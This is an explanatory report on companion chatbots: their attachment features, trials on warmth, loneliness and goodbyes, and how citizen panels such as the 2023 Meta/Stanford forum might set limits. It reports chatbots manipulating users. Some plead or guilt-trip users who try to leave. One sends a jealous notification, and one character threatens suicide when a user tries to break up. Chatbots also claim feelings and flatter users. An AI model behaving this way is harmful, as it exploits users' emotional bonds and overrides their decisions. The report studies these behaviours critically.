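# Citizen panels and the limits of emotional engagement in companion AI

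## What are companion chatbots and citizen panels?

Companion chatbots are programs that talk with a person like a friend, confidant or romantic partner. They run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies and also power assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies give these products features that tend to strengthen a user's emotional bond, such as a human-sounding voice or a plea not to leave, and people disagree about how far companies should go. A citizen panel is one way to approach that question. A public body, or sometimes a company, selects ordinary people by lottery so that the group resembles the population, gives them time and evidence, and asks for their judgement. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public.

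### Companion AI

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, distinguishes companion chatbots from general-purpose ones. Companion chatbots are designed and marketed for emotional support or social interaction, while general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built mainly to help with tasks. The commission treats both kinds alike for policy because it attributes the risks to the language model and to design features that both kinds share.

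Users' habits support that decision. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a companion app that launched in 2017, and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) interviewed 16 people who had entered a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Six had done so with a general assistant: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. A rule for apps marketed as companions would not have covered those six relationships. Companion AI therefore means any chatbot that its maker designs for friendship, emotional support or romance, or that people regularly use for them.

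How common is such use? Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 4 percent use chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice. Respondents could say yes to both, so the share who do at least one lies somewhere between 10 and 14 percent. (JCOTS adds the two figures and reports 14, which would be right only if nobody did both.)

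Larger published figures mostly reflect looser definitions or younger samples. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27 percent of American adults online as "AI companion users", but this includes anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment. About a fifth of that group, or 5 percent of adults online, had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. Companion use does seem more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

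### Attachment features and where they come from

An attachment feature is a product choice or model behaviour that tends to deepen a user's emotional bond with the chatbot, whether the bond helps or harms the user. Anyone who wants to limit such a feature needs to know which part of the product produces it, because different people control different parts.

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which lets it imitate almost any speaker, including a romantic partner. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on sample conversations and on ratings of its own replies, until it has a characteristic way of treating users. The chatbot's operator then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that is placed before every conversation and that users normally do not see. For example, the operator might tell the model to play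 a shy musician who has grown fond of the user. Users reach the model through an app, which includes the screens, voices, stored data, notifications, payments and age checks. OpenAI controls every layer of ChatGPT. A small companion company may rent a model from a larger developer, in which case it can rewrite the prompt and the app but has much less say over the training.

| Attachment feature | Main source | What else shapes it |
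|---|---|---|
| Humanlike voice and persona | App (voice, avatar) and system prompt (character) | Training, through the model's default manner |
| Claims to have feelings | Training | System prompt; text that the app displays |
| Memory of intimate details | App | Training, through the way the model brings up old details |
| Unprompted messages | App | System prompt and training, through the wording |
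| Romantic or sexual role play | Training and system prompt | App, through age checks and paid tiers |
| Flattery | Training | System prompt, which can ask for warmth or candour |
| Appeals to stay when a user leaves | Training and system prompt | App, through cancellation screens |

It is easier to tell whether a companion chatbot's behavior comes from the app's interface or its model than whether it comes from the model's training or its system prompt. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) with a fixed script and recorded 171 instances in which the product presented its character as human. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to the model's output, and could not place the other 20. An outsider who cannot read the system prompt cannot reliably tell which of those 84 came from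 training and which from the prompt.

A companion chatbot's voice and persona are largely designed, partly by users. Paradot gives its characters a job and a home city. Replika shows an animated figure in a room that the user can furnish. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants wanted to quit the app Kindroid but kept going back because the characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked.

Claims to have feelings can appear in both the model's output and the app's interface. Over a third of the instances that Rauh and colleagues logged implied that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. Some of these claims come from the model, and general assistants make them too. A DeepSeek user in Chen and Hiniker's study received the message "I wanted to tell you that I truly existed." Replika also has a diary screen that lists what the character "did" and "thought" while the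 user was away. A company could therefore train its model never to profess an emotion and still display one elsewhere in the app.

A companion app remembers users by saving facts or summaries and adding the relevant ones to the text the model reads before it replies. The model itself ordinarily keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Still, one woman told Chen and Hiniker that when her companion brought up a small detail from days before, she felt he had genuinely remembered it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) credits simulated memory with letting users sustain long commitments such as virtual marriages. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, recommends that users be able to delete or reset memories. Because the app stores the memories, a company could add this control without retraining the model.

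Unprompted messages depend even more clearly on the app, because a language model produces text only when other software calls it. Linky sent its test user dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens. The language model writes the wording. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's study who was visiting her boyfriend got a notification from her companion that read, "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

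The apps differ widely in romantic and sexual role play, which reflects their companies' choices. Rauh and colleagues recorded 32 instances of erotic or objectifying content, 24 of them in Linky and none in Replika. Romance can also begin with chatbots that weren't built for it. A woman who used Claude and Gemini told Chen and Hiniker that her relationship started when the chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked about the phrase, it invited her to agree to it.

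Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for flattery that consists of agreeing with users whatever the merits. Much of it comes from post-training. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings learns to agree. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) therefore proposes auditing models for excessive agreeableness and training them to disagree gently. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35 percent of companion users said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much.

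People outside the industry find appeals to stay the hardest feature to defend, and the apps vary here too. When Rauh and colleagues told each character that they meant to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!", Replika's character asked what was making them want to cancel, and HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but ended with the character walking away. These were single messages, so they show what the products can produce but not how often. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include a harsher case from Character.AI, where users write characters for one another to talk to. A character modelled on a mentally ill figure from a book threatened suicide when the participant tried to break up with it. The threat most likely came from the character description, which works much like a system prompt and was written by neither the developer nor the participant.

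### How a citizen panel works

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) traces the selection of officials and decision-makers by lottery to ancient Athens and describes its revival since about 2010. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of citizen panels run worldwide at over 1,000. Formats differ, but most panels share a sequence of steps.

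The lottery, or sortition, usually has two rounds. The organisers first send invitations to a large random set of households, and most recipients don't answer. Those who answer are not typical, so the organisers ask for their age, sex, education and region, then draw again with a fixed number of seats for each group. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer and 600 of them have a degree, in a country where only 30 percent of adults do. A panel of 100 then takes 30 of the 600 graduates and 70 of the 400 others, which gives each graduate a 5 percent chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 17.5 percent chance. The correction works only for traits that the organisers ask about. If they did not ask about chatbots, a panel of 100 that mirrored American adults would include about four people who use one for companionship, based on Pew's figure of 4 percent.

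Members then learn about the issue from a written briefing and from experts and interested parties, whom they can question. They discuss the issue in small groups, each with a facilitator to keep the discussion on topic and make sure quiet members get a turn. At the end, the panel gives its judgement. The types of panel differ mainly in size, length and the form of that judgement.

- A citizens' assembly is the largest type that writes its own recommendations, usually with 50 to 150 members who meet over several weekends and vote on each proposal. Ireland used mini-publics for same-sex marriage and abortion.
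- A citizens' jury has perhaps 12 to 24 members, lasts a few days and answers a narrower question after hearing witnesses.
- A consensus conference, a format that the Danish Board of Technology developed in the 1980s for disputes over new technology, gives a lay panel of about 15 people control of the agenda. They choose the questions, examine experts in public and write a joint report.
- A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, asks for no joint text at all. A few hundred people fill in the same questionnaire before and after their discussions, often alongside a control group that does not deliberate, and the result is the change in their answers.

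The choice of format matters if the panel is meant to produce a rule. An assembly or jury can draft a limit in its own words and attach conditions to it. A deliberative poll can only measure support for the options its organisers put on the questionnaire, but its results can be compared with figures for the rest of the population.

An ordinary survey records what people think on the day, one respondent at a time, without a panel's learning or discussion. A survey is better for measuring those views. Pew's sample had a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 100 people would have one of about 10. A panel is useful because it shows what its members think after hearing the arguments. A collective dialogue falls between the two. Hundreds or thousands of people answer open questions online in their own words and rate some of one another's answers. Software then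 picks out the statements that win wide support, in some versions across groups that otherwise disagree. Participants can raise ideas the organisers had not thought of, which a survey seldom allows, but they get little or no briefing and normally cannot question an expert.

### Who sets the limits now

Developers currently make most of the rules. Some write a model specification, a document that states how their model should behave, which is also called a constitution when they use it in training. A sentence in it about professing love, for example, can affect every product that runs on the model. Decisions about products matter as much. Manoli and colleagues recount that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users complained, and the company temporarily brought it back and began making its successor "warmer and friendlier". The makers of dedicated apps also keep broad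 discretion. Rauh and colleagues found that all five sets of terms implied that users were responsible for their own safety, and that four let the company change the terms immediately and without notice. Legislators have begun to respond. JCOTS counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 American states during 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July, most of it aimed at dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. The commission recommends that a new bill in Virginia target design features rather than content, and that lawmakers engage the communities it would affect.

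## What does the evidence on attachment leave for citizens to decide?

Members of a citizen panel would probably want to know whether attachment features hurt people before voting to limit any. Trials have shown that some features deepen attachment or keep people in a conversation longer than they intended. The evidence on loneliness and wellbeing is weaker, and most of the trials recruited people who did not already rely on a companion. Better studies will answer some of the remaining questions, but citizens will still have to decide for themselves what a company should be allowed to do to its users.

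### Do attachment features deepen attachment?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial of a chatbot at different levels of warmth. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, professed emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They added or subtracted fixed amounts of that pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to effusive. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

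At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4. Attachment, however, increased. People with a warmer version felt sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster over the month than that of people with a colder one, though most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose their chatbot. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth had the largest effect, and the most effusive version put people off. The team scored the typical model released in 2025 a little below that moderate level, so a limit aimed only at extravagant affection would miss the range with the largest effect.

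After the four weeks, though, people who used warmer versions had no better or worse emotional or social health than people who used colder ones. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations also made little difference, which is surprising given how much users say they value memory. The main weakness is that the participants were members of the public who had joined a study, and someone who downloads a companion app because they are lonely may respond differently. The model was also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

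De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at a single moment, the goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then announce that it was leaving, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies tried to hold the user back, for instance with guilt, a hint of something still to come or, in role play, a grab at the arm. The rate ran from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. On the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for mental wellness, it was zero. (With Flourish included, the overall figure is 31 percent.)

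To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. Those who got a teasing reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing", stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of the prolonged chats, three-quarters of participants repeated that they meant to leave. In a further experiment, the teasing reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect does not seem to depend on much of a bond. But every participant had only just met the chatbot, in a paid session, and the researchers did not measure wellbeing. It is unknown how the same reply affects someone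 who has talked to one character for a year.

### Does chatbot use make people lonelier?

It is harder to establish whether chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or talk, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. People who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person started on these measures. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, and some may have used the chatbot for longer because they were having a bad month.

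The comparisons that the team randomised gave small, mixed results. For the same amount of use, people who talked aloud ended slightly less lonely than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent on the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, reports that people who began with high emotional dependence reduced it more with an expressive voice than with text. This is a reason to be cautious about any rule that treats a humanlike voice as harmful in itself. Average loneliness also fell a little over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could just as easily be due to the season as to ChatGPT.

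In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) got round that problem by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and blocking the sites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The difference remained two weeks after the break ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change. Heavy daily users did not gain more from stopping than light users, which counts against the idea that each extra minute does damage.

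This trial has two weaknesses that a panel should hear about. About 86 percent of the two-week group finished, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, although the result held when the researchers corrected for the difference. More importantly, 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The trial is therefore evidence that a useful machine can displace small exchanges between people, and it has little to do with attachment.

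*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run evidence on people who use companions as companions. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, a dropout rate of 63 percent. Users who kept up intensive, companionable or confiding use reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they also spent less time with other people in person. But the researchers measured use, time with others and wellbeing together in the second survey, so the same figures would appear if unhappy people were withdrawing from friends and turning to the app. The case that companions increase loneliness therefore rests on one small experimental effect among people who mostly used ChatGPT for tasks, plus correlations among people who used companions. It may well be right, but a briefing that presented it as established would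 mislead a panel.

### What do users gain?

The benefits also have experimental support, some of it better matched to companion use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot temporarily relieved loneliness, both after one conversation and over a week. The companion worked better than YouTube, a journal or a task-focused assistant, and about as well as talking to a human stranger. It seems to have helped because users felt heard. In another study, college students given a wellness companion for six weeks improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who were not.

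A different experiment in the same review found that daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion. The comparison slightly favored the human pairs because they had met face to face beforehand, but it still helps put the YouTube result in perspective. That result shows that a companion is better than some other ways to spend an evening alone, and many lonely people have no willing peer to text. It is unclear how long the relief lasts. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots lifted people's mood more than colder ones straight after a conversation, but the lift shrank over the month.

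These benefits bear more on whether companions should exist than on which features they should have. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* defines a companion as harmful if people end up worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. Someone whose companion gets them through a divorce can be better off than they would be without it, but still worse off than they could have been if it would have helped as much without pleading with them to stay up. The second comparison is the relevant one for a panel on attachment features, but few experiments make it. Among those that do, Kirk compared five levels of warmth, De Freitas and colleagues tested alternative goodbyes, and Fang compared voices.

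### Where do the reviews leave the evidence?

*AI Companions*, published by Linthicum and six co-authors in September 2026, summarises a workshop that Stanford and Anthropic organised in November 2025 for researchers, campaigners and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. The seven authors credit companions with reducing loneliness and with giving people somewhere to explore their identity, practise social skills or find support they cannot get elsewhere. They also warn that the same design features can produce dependency, isolation and manipulation, and they leave the net effect as an open empirical question. That seems a fair reading of the trials. But five of the seven also wrote the Character.AI study and the other two work at Anthropic, so a panel that heard from this group would need other witnesses as well.

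In November 2026 the UK communications regulator published a discussion paper, Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), alongside research on how people in Britain use chatbots. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, the research found that 81 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64 percent of adults. About 9 percent of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or for someone to talk to. A panel cannot learn from these figures how chatbot use affects children. Evidence on those effects is limited. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, found documented cases of emotional harm among both adults and minors but little scientific research on minors.

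*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* links possible causes, such as commercial incentives or training that rewards engagement, to traits of the chatbot, and those traits to possible harms, such as lost autonomy or weaker human relationships. One of the traits is the lack of a natural ending. Unlike a human friend, who may move away or die, a chatbot can stay available indefinitely, and a user may come to feel responsible for it. The paper quotes a Replika user who stopped talking to the chatbot for a day after wondering what would become of it if the user were ever unable to return. One suggested remedy comes from Tamagotchi, the virtual pets of the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left on good terms. The links between causes, traits and harms are explicitly speculative, and each would need its own test, so a panel could use the paper to see what researchers have not yet checked.

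### What would better studies leave open?

One way to separate questions of fact from questions of value is to ask whether two people who accept every finding could still disagree. They could easily disagree about which features a company should switch off. Whether daily use increases loneliness is a question of fact, and one more good trial would help answer it more than a panel's vote would.

Experts disagree about which emotional features companion AI should have. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise in which thirteen researchers sorted the features behind emotional reliance into ones to keep, ones to turn off and ones they were unsure about. They identified only a few as clear risks, notably humanlike self-presentation and flattery, and some of the researchers thought users should be free to choose even those. Participants in the Stanford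 workshop disagreed about erotic role play for adults, how much intimacy a companion should foster, and where protection becomes paternalism. Their disagreement did not come from a lack of data, and their training gives them no special authority to settle it.

**How much risk to a few justifies a limit on many?** Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who used a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, one extra person came to want it more while liking it less. When the warmth came with emotional conversation, as it usually would in a companion app, the figure was one in 11. Among 1,000 users, that would be about 90 people beyond those who would have shown the pattern anyway. The pattern is a warning sign rather than an injury, and serious cases are probably much rarer. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) concludes that risk seems to be concentrated among heavy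 users, who are often vulnerable and isolated. These users may also have the most to gain from a companion. Better research could produce a more reliable number than 90 and measure how badly off those people are, but it could not determine how much warmth all the other users should give up for them.

Because the research is unfinished, citizens also have to decide whether a company should have to show that a feature is safe before using it, or whether critics should have to show that it does harm. The answer depends on whether it seems worse to leave a harmful feature in place or to ban a harmless one. Researchers can estimate the chance of each mistake. A panel that waited for them to finish would in effect be leaving critics to prove harm.

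**Is comfort acceptable from a machine that may feel nothing?** Robert Mahari, a researcher who has analysed ChatGPT logs, told Mashable's *Everything you need to know about AI companions* (2025) that people can now have "a relationship that consists only of receiving". Research can address some of the worries about this. Cheong and colleagues suggest that people who get used to endless patience may lose some of their tolerance for friends, who get tired and say hurtful things, and a long enough study could check that. Researchers can also measure what users believe. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warmer chatbot raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. But suppose a user knows exactly what the chatbot is, keeps all their friends and sleeps better for being told each night that someone missed them. Some people would see nothing wrong with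 that. Others would say the user is settling for a false kind of care, and that a company should not sell it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* counts deception as a harm whatever it does to the user's mood, and a panel could accept or reject that view.

**What does a company owe its users when a product closes or changes?** AIBM reports withdrawal-like symptoms when services shut down, and De Freitas and colleagues describe reactions close to grief when Replika removed its erotic role play. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one user wrote, "I lost my only friend overnight." Studies could show how long such distress lasts and whether a month's warning eases it, but not whether a company that encouraged the bond owes its users that warning, a copy of their conversations, continued access to the old version or only a refund. A panel would face the same question about its own proposals, because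 a new limit on affection would also be an unwelcome change for people already attached to a companion. Members would have to decide whether to apply the limit to existing relationships at once, gradually or not at all.

### How do the two kinds come apart in one feature?

Appeals to stay are a good test because researchers know roughly how often several apps produced them in 2025, and that they delay people by roughly 30 to 90 seconds in a first conversation. Researchers do not know whether the appeals still work after months of use, whether the delays add up to lost sleep, or whether some regular users like them. These questions need further study, and a panel should ask for the answers rather than guess.

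In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single goodbye from an imaginary companion app. Needy and coercive replies made readers more inclined to leave the app and to warn others about it. The reply that promised "one more thing" did no worse than a neutral farewell on either measure, although readers rated it as more manipulative. A panel that guessed from how unpleasant the messages looked might well ban the coercive replies but allow this one, which had kept people in the live chats longer than any other.

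Suppose the missing studies are done and the results are reassuring. The appeals keep regular users for an extra minute a night, nobody sleeps less because of them, and some users find them sweet. One panel member might then drop the objection. Another might keep it, believing that a person who says they are leaving has made a decision and the company should not work against it, even for a minute. A third might allow the appeals only for users who have asked for a clingy character. A panel exists to work through disagreements like this one, which remains even though the members agree on the facts.

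A panel has much less evidence to go on for unprompted messages. None of the trials described here varied them, so the evidence doesn't show whether a notification that expresses jealousy draws users away from other people or merely irritates them. Members could still decide whether to allow such messages, but to set a daily limit they would need either a study or agreement on who should bear the risk until one is done.

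## What did the Meta and Stanford forum decide about humanlike and romantic chatbots?

In October 2023 Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave towards people. After a weekend of discussion, about three-quarters of the 1,545 participants wanted developers to train chatbots for friendly companionship only, not romance. But many of them also thought users should be free to do anything legal with a chatbot, and the discussions barely changed average opinion on romance. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to flirt with adults and, until a reporter asked about it, with children.

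### How the forum worked

James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford ran the poll with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats it as four separate deliberations, because the organisers recruited people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States independently and each country met in its own language. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users.

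The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 adults from its online panels, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these people and put the other 1,502 in a control group to answer the same two surveys as the participants, but without any briefing or discussion. Of those invited, 1,545 (39 percent) took part, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

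Chang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the forum's results apply to the general population of each country. YouGov weighted the results by age, sex and education, but not by interest in AI. People join its panels by choice, and fewer than one in ten of those it interviewed took part in the forum. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, although ChatGPT was less than a year old at the time.

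Participants received a 50-page briefing and attended two online sessions of about three hours each. They talked by video in groups of roughly 8 to 12, then questioned a panel of six experts. Software moderated the groups by running the queue of speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting people who had said little. The agenda had 38 proposals, which left less than ten minutes for each, including the time spent with the experts.

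Democracy Technologies, a publication invited to observe, watched one group discuss romance. The first speaker had no objection as long as users knew what they were talking to, and mentioned *Her*, a film about a lonely man who falls in love with a voice assistant. Another found the idea creepy but suggested it might do less harm than prostitution. The observer also noticed that there was a lot of silence because many people didn't realise they could end their turn early, and that some participants kept their cameras off and never spoke.

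Participants were judging the chatbots of 2023. They could not have heard about the large trials of warm chatbots and manipulative goodbyes, which researchers began publishing in 2025, and few people had yet spent months talking to a chatbot as capable as today's.

### What participants supported

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table gives the percentage in favour before and after, using Chang and colleagues' published figures.

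| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be humanlike (no conditions stated) | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| As humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to offer support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
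| Use tactics to draw out "deepest thoughts and feelings" to offer support, only if the user is informed | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |
| Train chatbots to limit conversations to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots any way they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Let users interact with chatbots any way they desire within legal bounds, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

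After the forum, between 64 and 79 percent of participants opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users, but a majority in every country accepted it if users are informed.

Many of those who accepted a very humanlike chatbot for informed users may have had only a single notice at sign-up in mind. When participants were asked separately how often a chatbot should tell people that it is a bot, the most popular answer in all four countries was once, at registration, which 39 to 49 percent chose after the discussions. Support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent in the United States and from 22 to 6 percent in Spain.

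The majorities for emotional cues and probing tactics also need careful reading, because both proposals mentioned a benefit, "the greatest potential support", and a safeguard, that the user is informed. Participants saw arguments against both proposals in the briefing, but neither proposal covered a chatbot that draws out someone's feelings to keep them online. Germans in particular distinguished between the two behaviours, with 76 percent willing to let a chatbot respond to emotional cues but only 56 percent willing to let it coax out a user's deepest thoughts.

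Memory had the strongest support. Between 78 and 88 percent favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if users were informed and could see and delete their history. Only 25 to 38 percent supported it if users were not informed. Participants were less convinced that chatbots would help with loneliness. Spain was the only country where a majority ended up agreeing that "people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots".

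The proposals did not cover several attachment features: professing love, sending unprompted messages and pleading with a user who wants to leave. None of them distinguished adults from children.

### Why the answers on romance conflict

The last three rows of the table are hard to reconcile. In Brazil, 78 percent of participants wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship, and 64 percent wanted users to be free to interact with them in any legal way. Those figures add up to 142 percent, so at least 42 percent of Brazilian participants must have supported both. By the same arithmetic, the overlap was at least 25 percent in Germany, 24 percent in Spain and 15 percent in the United States.

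Someone can consistently hold both views, because the first proposal is about how a developer should train its product and the second is about what users may do. They might think Meta shouldn't build a chatbot that flirts, but also that nobody should stop an adult from trying to start a romance with a chatbot.

That doesn't explain the gap between the last two rows. Romance with a chatbot is legal for adults in all four countries, so anyone who accepts every lawful use, even by uninformed users, should also accept romance for informed ones. Yet the broader permission was more popular in every country, by 5 points in the United States, 10 in Germany and Spain, and 26 in Brazil. The most likely reason is the wording. "Including romantic relationships" makes people think of something many find creepy, while "within legal bounds" sounds like a limit even though it rules out very little. Some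 people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The organisers didn't test different wordings on different groups, so there is no way to separate these explanations using the data.

Depending on which row they quoted, a campaigner could claim overwhelming support for a ban on romantic chatbots, and a company could claim that almost half the public or more would allow them. Neither would be a fair summary. The forum is good evidence that most participants did not want chatbots in general to offer romance. It is weak evidence that they would forbid it to an adult who wants it and knows what the chatbot is. More people opposed that than accepted it in every country, but only in Germany did opponents reach a majority, at 50.5 percent. (Chang and colleagues' text puts opposition at 45 percent or more in every country, but their own table gives 42.6 percent for the United States.)

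The proposals also made no distinction between types of chatbot. A participant who disliked a general assistant flirting with people might have accepted a dedicated romance app with an age check, but the forum didn't offer that option. Anyone writing a rule based on the result would need to ask more precise questions.

### How much did the discussions change?

Subtracting the control group's average change from the participants' gives an estimate of the discussions' effect. The before-and-after figures alone aren't enough, because people who answer a survey twice often change their answers anyway. They may have thought about the subject in between, seen something in the news or just picked a different number.

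In Brazil, participants' average support for the use of emotional cues rose by 0.48 points on the 0-to-10 scale. It rose by 0.49 among the controls, who had discussed nothing, so the participants' rise is not evidence that the forum changed their views. In the United States, support for very humanlike chatbots for informed users rose by 0.10 among participants and by 0.40 among controls.

Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 times in all. The difference between participants and controls was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 30 cases. If the forum had had no effect and the tests were independent, chance alone would produce about 7 such differences. The tests are not independent, because the same people answered many related questions, but 30 is probably too many for chance to explain, which suggests that the forum changed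 some opinions. In the other 114 cases, any effect was too small for the comparison to detect.

The clearest effects concerned memory rather than emotion. Support for using past conversations without telling users fell by 1.15 points more among Brazilian participants than among Brazilian controls, and by 0.60 points more in the United States. Support for the proposals in the table changed less. Seven of the eight have a comparison with controls, giving 28 tests across four countries, of which six were significant. Spanish and German participants became more favourable to emotional cues, Spanish participants also became more favourable to humanlike chatbots for informed users, and Brazilians became even more opposed to humanlike chatbots that do not inform the user. The other two significant results were changes in German views on romance. None of the seven proposals had a significant result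 in the United States.

In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 0.60 points relative to the controls, and support for limiting chatbots to friendship fell by 0.43. The share of Germans opposed to informed romance hardly changed, from 50.2 to 50.5 percent, so the net gain in supporters came from people who had been neutral or had no opinion. The table shows a similar rise in support in Spain, from 30 to 37 percent, but average support rose slightly more among the Spanish controls than among participants.

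Another problem with the German result is that participants and controls already differed before the forum. Participants gave informed romance an average of 3.77, while controls gave it 4.83. The two groups also differed significantly on 12 other proposals, far more than in any other country. The organisers assigned people at random, but only 40 percent of the invited Germans turned up, while 81 percent of the controls completed the second survey, so the two groups may have ended up with different kinds of people.

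Regression to the mean could therefore explain part of the shift. If the participants' first answers were unusually strict partly by chance, their second answers would tend to be closer to everyone else's even without the forum. There is less reason to expect this if the participants really were stricter people. The averages are not enough to tell which was the case. German participants moved closer to the German controls but were still stricter after the forum, at 4.31 against 4.76.

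An average can also stay the same while people move in opposite directions. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, checked for this in the 2023 data by comparing pairs of people in which one favoured a proposal more than the other in the first survey. Their results imply that, on a typical question, about 69 of every 100 pairs kept the same order in the second survey among controls, and about 66 among participants. On 41 of 44 questions, discussion changed people's relative order more than repeating the survey did, but not by much.

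Among the controls, 69 pairs in 100 kept their order, compared with the 50 expected if people had answered at random and the 100 expected if nobody had changed their mind. The controls' answers were not very stable, which is understandable for questions that most people had probably never considered. A panel's percentages on a new technology are therefore less reliable than they look, even apart from any problems with the wording of the questions.

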